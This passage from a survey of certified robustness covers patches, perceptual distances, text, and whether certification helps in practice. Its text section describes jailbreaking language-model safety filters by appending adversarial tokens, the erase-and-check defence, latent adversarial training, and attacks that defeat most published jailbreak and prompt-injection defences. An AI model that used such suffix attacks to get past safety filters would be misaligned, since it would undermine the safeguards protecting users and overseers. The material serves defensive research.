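The other method works out what the original image could have looked like. If the attacker rotated the image by between 23 and 26 degrees, each received pixel limits the values of a few original pixels. In one example, the method narrows an original pixel's value to between 0.73 and 1. These ranges give an error bound for that particular image, but they take a lot of computation and can be loose.

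### Patches

A patch can contain any image but covers only one region of the picture, and *PatchCleanser* (2021) uses this to certify any image classifier. It covers parts of the picture with masks, chosen so that at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever it is. According to *PatchCURE* (2023), if the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks are s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a patch 5 pixels wide on a CIFAR-10 image and a spacing of 6, 25 masks of 10 by 10 pixels are enough.

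The defence first classifies one copy of the image per mask. If all copies get the same label, it returns that label. If they disagree, it adds every possible second mask, one at a time, to each copy with a minority label. If no second mask changes a copy's label, the defence returns that minority label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, which takes 325 runs to check in this example. Then no patch of the stated size can change the defence's answer:

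- One mask hides the patch, and that copy gets the right label. If all copies agree, they agree on the right label.
- A wrong minority label never survives, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the right label.
- If the right label is in the minority, it survives on the copy whose first mask hides the patch.
- If no minority label survives, the right label must be the majority label.

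On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The defender has to choose a maximum patch size in advance, and larger patches need larger masks, which hide more of the subject. PatchCleanser therefore trains its classifier on partly covered images, and *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) looks for better ways to do this training. PatchCURE aims to reduce the computation. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the approach to classifiers that give an image several labels, and still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defence for single labels.

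### Moving brightness and learning from examples

The Wasserstein distance can also compare two images by how much brightness has to move between pixels and how far. Small shifts and warps therefore count as small changes. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) introduced the first certified defence designed for this distance. The defence describes a change as flows of brightness between pixels and adds noise to the flows, so that an existing L_1 certificate applies. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) tested the defence on signals that vary over time. The defence raised accuracy slightly against small attacks, but gave no reasonable protection at a distance of about 0.06.

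Some image changes, such as different lighting, have no convenient formula. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), Wong and Kolter learn them from pairs of original and altered images. A generative network takes an original image and a short code and produces an altered image. The perturbation set contains every output whose code lies within a chosen radius, so smoothing over the code can certify a classifier against the set. They also define measures of how well the set fits real altered images, which matters because the certificate doesn't cover a real lighting change that the generator cannot reproduce.

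### Perceptual distances

LPIPS, a perceptual distance, compares the activations that two images produce in a fixed neural network, AlexNet. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gave the first certificates for this distance. Its classifier stores labelled points, called prototypes, in the space of activations, and gives an image the label of the nearest one. If the nearest prototype with the right label is 0.6 away and the nearest with a wrong label is 1.0 away, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the answer, because it would add less than 0.2 to the first distance and remove less than 0.2 from the second.

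On CIFAR-10, the classifier had 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy. A network that Laidlaw and colleagues had adversarially trained for the same distance had 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% accuracy under attack. But the certified classifier's accuracy fell to 23% under L_infinity attacks of 2/255 and to 0% at 8/255. AlexNet is easy to fool, so a faint pixel change can cause a large change in LPIPS and fall outside the certified ball.

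In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) address this weakness by certifying the perceptual distance itself. They train a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to imitate DreamSim, a leading perceptual metric, and scale its outputs to length 1. Changing an image by epsilon in the L_2 norm can then alter its perceptual distance from another image by at most epsilon.

DreamSim and LipSim were both tested on predicting which of two pictures people find more similar to a third. DreamSim agreed with people 96.2% of the time, but only 0.9% of the time under an L_2 attack of size 2 on the third picture. Under the same attack, LipSim's agreement fell from 85.6% to 72.2%. A version of LipSim trained for wider margins agreed with people on 82.9% of the questions, with a certificate at radius 36/255 for 66.4% and at 108/255 for 23.5%. These certificates cover similarity judgements under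 L_2 changes, not a classifier's predictions under every change that people would find small.

### Noise shaped by similar images

In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) derive the perturbation set from the data. They find each image's 500 nearest neighbours in the training set and compute the directions in which these neighbours vary most. They then add noise in proportion to that variation, so noisy copies of a face differ in features such as the mouth, eyes or skin tone instead of looking grainy.

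If the neighbours have standard deviation s in some direction, the certificate extends a distance of rs in that direction, where r = σΦ⁻¹(p) is the usual smoothing radius. The certified region is therefore an ellipsoid. With r = 0.75, it extends 1.5 in a direction where s is 2, but only 0.075 where s is 0.1. It has no width outside the directions the neighbours span. An image has many thousands of dimensions, so even a faint change to a single pixel will nearly always fall outside the region.

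The table shows certified accuracy for a network that decides whether a person in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is smiling.

| σ | Ordinary smoothing | Manifold smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 92% |
| 1 | 45% | 86% |

At the two highest noise levels, ordinary smoothing probably just gives every face the same answer. Niazi and colleagues confirm this for σ = 1, where it always answers "not smiling".

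The comparison favours the new method in several ways. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that the same σ produces noise of different sizes in the two methods. Ordinary smoothing needs a network trained on noisy images, but they did not train theirs that way. The figures count any correctly classified image with a positive radius, however small, and come from only 100 test images.

A more serious problem is that the proof doesn't match how a deployed system would handle an attacker's altered image. As in ordinary smoothing, the proof requires the same noise for the original image x and the altered image z, so it uses the noise chosen for x on both. A deployed system receives only z, so it would find z's neighbours and use their noise instead.

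A one-dimensional example shows how this can fail. Let the base classifier answer "A" between −1 and 1 and "B" elsewhere. At x = 0, noise with standard deviation 0.5 gives "A" 95.4% of the vote and a certified radius of 0.84. At z = 0.5, which is within that radius, the same noise gives "A" 84% of the vote, so "A" still wins, as the certificate guarantees. But if the system uses a standard deviation of 2 at z because z's neighbours are more spread out, "A" gets only 37% and the system answers "B". A certificate computed at z doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't cover the answer the system would give at x with x's noise.

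Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, had found this gap in earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input. They prove that a valid certificate is possible if the noise level changes slowly enough from one input to the next, but the limit on that change becomes very strict in high dimensions. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) adds that one later design did not notably improve certified accuracy over fixed noise. Niazi and colleagues cite the result and respond by fixing the noise at x. That makes their theorem correct, but it certifies a separate classifier for each original image, so it does not protect a system that has to choose the noise from an altered image.

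### Text

A ball of pixel changes has no direct counterpart in text. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be shifted by 8/255 as a pixel value can. The model turns each token into a vector, but most points near that vector correspond to no token. Distance is also a poor measure of change in meaning, since words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

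One solution is to list the permitted changes. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Robin Jia and colleagues gave each word a list of similar words that an attacker may use instead. A ten-word sentence with five options for each word has almost 10 million versions. IBP covers them all at once by drawing a box around the vectors of each word's options. The trained models kept 75% accuracy under substitution attacks on film reviews. In 2020, Mao Ye and colleagues instead took a vote over random substitutions, a form of smoothing that also works for large models. Both guarantees depend on the lists, which may leave out a harmless synonym or include a word that changes the meaning.

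*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Aounon Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which gives a guarantee against added tokens. An attacker might append a string of nonsense to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. The defence removes up to 20 tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags the full version or any shortened one. If the attacker added at most 20 tokens, one of these 21 versions is the original request, so the defence catches every request that the filter would have caught without the addition. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, it caught more than 90% of the harmful requests tested.

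The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a suffix of up to 20 tokens requires 21 checks, and a single block anywhere requires about 1,800. If the attacker can scatter 20 tokens throughout the prompt, there are more than 10^20 versions to check. Each extra check also makes it more likely that a harmless prompt is rejected. The guarantee does not apply if the attacker rewords the request.

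L_2 balls do have a use inside language models, where each token is represented by a vector of activations. In latent adversarial training, an attack searches a ball around these activations for a change that makes the model misbehave, and the model is then trained to behave well despite it. In 2024, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues found that this made models harder to jailbreak, or trick into breaking their rules. The ball's radius is a training setting and doesn't describe what an attacker can do. An attacker can type only text, and the method does not establish which texts keep the activations inside the ball.

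Certificates for internal representations have the same gap. In 2026, Niazi and colleagues certified an ImageNet classifier against changes to its concept activations, which are numbers that each represent a recognisable feature. They reached 63.8% certified accuracy at σ = 0.5, but this result does not establish which changes to a photograph are safe.

Researchers are still far from a general guarantee for chatbots. Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that security problems for language models are less clearly defined than those for image classifiers, and harder to solve. Later that year, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

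### Combining guarantees

To certify a classifier against rotation and darkening together, the verifier has to cover every combination of the two, because separate certificates for each do not cover an image that is both rotated and darkened. The number of certificates therefore multiplies with each added change. Rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, split into 1-degree parts, need 60 certificates. Shifts of up to one pixel either way, horizontally and vertically, split into 0.2-pixel steps, need 100. Covering both together takes 6,000, and adding a third change with 20 parts brings the total to 120,000.

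Smoothing does better, but certified accuracy still falls as changes are combined. On CIFAR-10, TSS certifies 63.6% of images for 30-degree rotations, 61.4% if the attacker can also change the brightness by 20%, and 55.2% with an additional L_2 change of 0.05. The ImageNet figures are 30.4%, 26.8% and 26.6%. The last combination still leaves out hue shifts, warps, patches and fog. A verifier can't include them until someone supplies a formula, a size limit or a set of examples for each.

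## Is L_p certification useful in practice?

L_p certification helps developers train and compare classifiers, and it suits small control networks whose inputs are physical measurements. It gives image classifiers little protection against real attackers, who seldom need to keep their changes to an image small. There is little public evidence that any deployed system relies on it.

### Do real attackers keep their changes small?

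Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make changes nobody could notice. They found none, but did find plausible attackers with looser limits.

| What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| The content must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
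| The input must not look suspicious | Walking past face-recognition cameras and guards in disguise |
| The input must carry a payload | Spam and malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |
| The change must be unnoticeable | None found |

An L_p certificate covers only small changes to an input, but some attackers can make large ones. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture to avoid detection, because viewers will still watch it. Someone who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, and the cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

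Gilmer and colleagues call their examples sketches, so records of actual attacks are better evidence. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. But the sample left out pages that the detector classified confidently, and a successful optimised attack would probably be among those.

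Robustness to small changes does not stop simple attacks. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained at an L_infinity radius of 0.3. When they could change only background pixels, but by any amount, its accuracy fell to 0%. When they drew random lines across the digits, they needed a median of six tries to find an error.

An attacker who can choose the starting image may not need to change it at all. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it succeeds more often against models with lower clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network trained for certification at 8/255 has 54.2% clean accuracy, so it mislabels nearly half of unaltered images, while the best ordinary classifier mislabels about one in 200.

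Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues on this point. He argued that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models. He suggested choosing a model by how often attacks are likely to occur.

That method gives very different results for different certified networks. If every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds, certified accuracy equals accuracy under attack, all errors are equally serious, and attackers stay inside the ball, then the network certified at 8/255 makes fewer errors than the ordinary classifier only when more than 56% of inputs are attacks. Under the same assumptions, the threshold is 8% for the LipNeXt network with 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at an L_2 radius of 0.14.

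### Is L_p robustness a minimal requirement?

Mangal and colleagues reply that L_p robustness is a minimum that any safe classifier should meet. An attacker allowed to make any change that preserves the content can also make a tiny one, so a classifier that fails inside a small L_p ball can't be robust to that attacker.

The argument works if the attacker can edit the image file. An attacker who has to work through a camera usually can't set each pixel separately, so the ball contains images they could never produce. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that critics find the threat model too strong for this reason, and that critics also find it too weak.

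Meeting a minimum requirement also doesn't help much if other attacks remain easy. A phisher who can no longer evade detection by adding faint noise to an image can still crop it. Kang and colleagues found on ImageNet that training for a larger L_infinity radius can make a network more vulnerable to other changes.

Mangal and colleagues have a better argument, which doesn't depend on an attacker. If a meaningless change alters the answer, the model must be using features that a person would consider irrelevant. They also cite work on vision-based control systems in which models tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. Murray's CIFAR-10 network showed the same pattern. This supports using L_p robustness as a sign of a model's quality, though not as a defence against attacks.

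They also argue that methods developed for L_p balls carry over to other changes, and the certificates for rotation, hue and brightness support this. This is a good reason to study L_p balls, but a proof of robustness within an L_p ball does not establish robustness to those other changes.

Finally, they argue that nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning in general. One could use a second network to test whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

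A threat model can be useful without a general definition of similarity. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to start from at least one real system and the people who attack it, and to justify any loss of clean accuracy in that setting. The result may be a narrow set of allowed changes that a verifier can handle, such as patches that cover at most 2% of an image.

### Can a certificate show that an input is clean?

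Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate cannot be used to distinguish a clean input from an attacked one, because the certified label may be wrong. They give the example of a useless smoothed classifier that assigns 75% of the votes to the same class for every input. With noise of σ = 0.5, it would still certify a radius of 0.34 around every image.

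Mangal and colleagues prove that any input passing a certified check at run time is not an adversarial example, provided that the attacker changed the original by no more than the certified radius. The theorem fails without that assumption, so it is compatible with the spoofed certificates of Ghiasi and colleagues, which rely on larger changes.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a real system can rely on its inputs staying within the limit. Software can't measure how far an input is from an original it has never seen, so the limit has to come from something outside the classifier, such as the known tolerance of a sensor.

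A missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack, because Murray's certifier found no certificate for 54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Cullen and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information for a user.

### Can certificates help an attacker?

The same group had shown that certificates can make attacks more efficient in *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Their attack uses certificates in two stages:

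1. While the label is still right, each step goes just beyond the certified radius, because the ball contains no adversarial examples.
2. Once the label is wrong, the attack moves back towards the original by slightly less than the certified radius of the wrong label. Every point in that ball also gets the wrong label.

If the search first finds a wrong label at distance 1.4 and the certified radius there is 0.5, the attacker can immediately reduce the change to just over 0.9. The table compares this attack with PGD on smoothed networks with σ = 0.5. The median sizes are L_2 norms, calculated over successful attacks only.

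| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median size | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | with certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet | with certificates | 63% | 1.14 | 4.49 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 51.46 |

The CIFAR-10 comparison is fair, and the improvement in size is modest. On ImageNet, the attack with certificates succeeded on fewer images, so its median may be smaller partly because it leaves out the difficult ones.

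Every successful attack in these experiments lay outside the certified radius, so no certificate was false. The experiments compared attacks on the same smoothed networks, so they don't show that smoothing made any network easier to attack.

Cullen and colleagues recommend that operators release only the predicted label, because anyone who knows σ and the vote shares can calculate the certified radius. They did not test how well this works. Withholding the vote shares could slow down an outsider who can only send queries, but research on certification usually assumes that the attacker has the model and can therefore compute the certificates anyway.

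### Problems with the method and with its presentation

Cullen and colleagues' broadest worry is "security theater", where a guarantee makes users feel safe without protecting them. A company that hears "certified" may drop other precautions. They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and respond that the word "guarantee" makes complacency likely. This is plausible, but they present no study of how users of certified classifiers behave.

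Some of their objections would apply no matter how carefully people described certificates, while others are about the description or how an operator runs the system.

| Objection | What it concerns | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate does not show whether someone altered the input | method | Combine it with other screening and human review |
| A certificate for one norm covers little of another | method | Certify for the likely threat, or for several norms at once |
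| Certificates guide attackers | operation | Give certificates only to trusted users |
| A radius of 2 means little on its own | presentation | Explain it in terms of the data, such as how close other clean inputs are |
| "Certified" sounds like "secure" | presentation | State the threat model, the radius and the data |

Cullen and colleagues also want researchers to report time, memory and how far the computation can be parallelised in a common format. The VNN-COMP competition does something similar for verifiers that propagate bounds, but it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. Cullen and colleagues recommend that software development follow the example of OpenDP, an open project for privacy tools whose contributors check both the code and the proofs.

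### Which decision does each use support?

Mangal and colleagues distinguish between certifying robustness during training, on a test set before deployment, and on each input at run time.

Certified training doesn't guarantee robustness by itself, but it makes later proofs of robustness faster and more likely to succeed. On CIFAR-10 at an L_∞ radius of 8/255, adversarially trained networks have much higher clean accuracy and do better under known attacks, so certified training makes sense there only for someone who needs a proof. At small L_2 radii, certified training reduces accuracy much less.

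Certification on a test set helps people decide whether to release a model or which model to choose. Suppose a buyer requires at least 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs under any L_2 change of up to 0.14. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7% on 10,000 test images meets that requirement, even after subtracting 1.5 points for sampling error, provided nobody tuned the network on those images. The figure would not help a buyer who is worried about cropped or rotated photographs, or about an attacker who picks the photographs.

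At run time, the system can accept certified answers and refer the rest to a person. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network, this policy would refer 54% of unaltered images, and 22% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. LipNeXt would do better at almost the same radius, since it gives a correct, certified answer for 81.7% of images.

The check also has to be fast. Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing and most other methods too slow, and recommend Lipschitz networks, whose Lipschitz constant developers can compute in advance. Because attackers can cause refusals on purpose, run-time certification is useful only where refusing to answer is safe. For example, it could suit a cheque reader, which can pass a doubtful cheque to a clerk, but not a moving car, which can't wait for a person to decide.

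### Who uses certification, and who asks for it?

Norm-based proofs are best suited to small control networks. Katz and colleagues verified a prototype for aircraft collision avoidance with five inputs, which describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. A range for each input has a physical meaning and can represent sensor error. Together the ranges form a box, which becomes an L_infinity ball once each input is rescaled. Their tests show that verifying such networks is feasible, but not that any aircraft in service depends on this verification.

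ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), a voluntary international standard numbered 24029-2, explains how to use formal proofs at each stage of a network's life cycle. It assesses robustness by whether the output stays the same over a domain that the developer specifies, and does not define robustness by a norm. One of its examples is whether a network still recognises a car after any rotation within 5 degrees. It also mentions air traffic collision avoidance as a case where developers can state properties for all valid inputs, because each input has a clear meaning.

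NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning also leaves the norm unspecified, describing adversarial examples as similar to the original, for instance by "certain distance metrics". It lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three kinds of defence that have proved resilient, but warns that smoothing lowers accuracy and formal verification scales poorly.

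*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". It defines these as inputs designed to make a model err, but sets no norm, radius or minimum accuracy. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. A provider could offer an L_p certificate as evidence, but nothing in the article requires one or makes it sufficient. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in these rules and a gap between their terms and those of machine-learning research.

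According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws.

There is little evidence that L_p certification is deployed. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certified defences were not widely adopted, and Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research projects on certification remained at low technology readiness levels. None of the standards, rules and papers discussed here names a product that relies on an L_p certificate, although companies may use certificates without saying so publicly. NIST notes that formal verification is so expensive that even in avionics and cryptography, where it has a long history, developers use it mainly where regulations require it.
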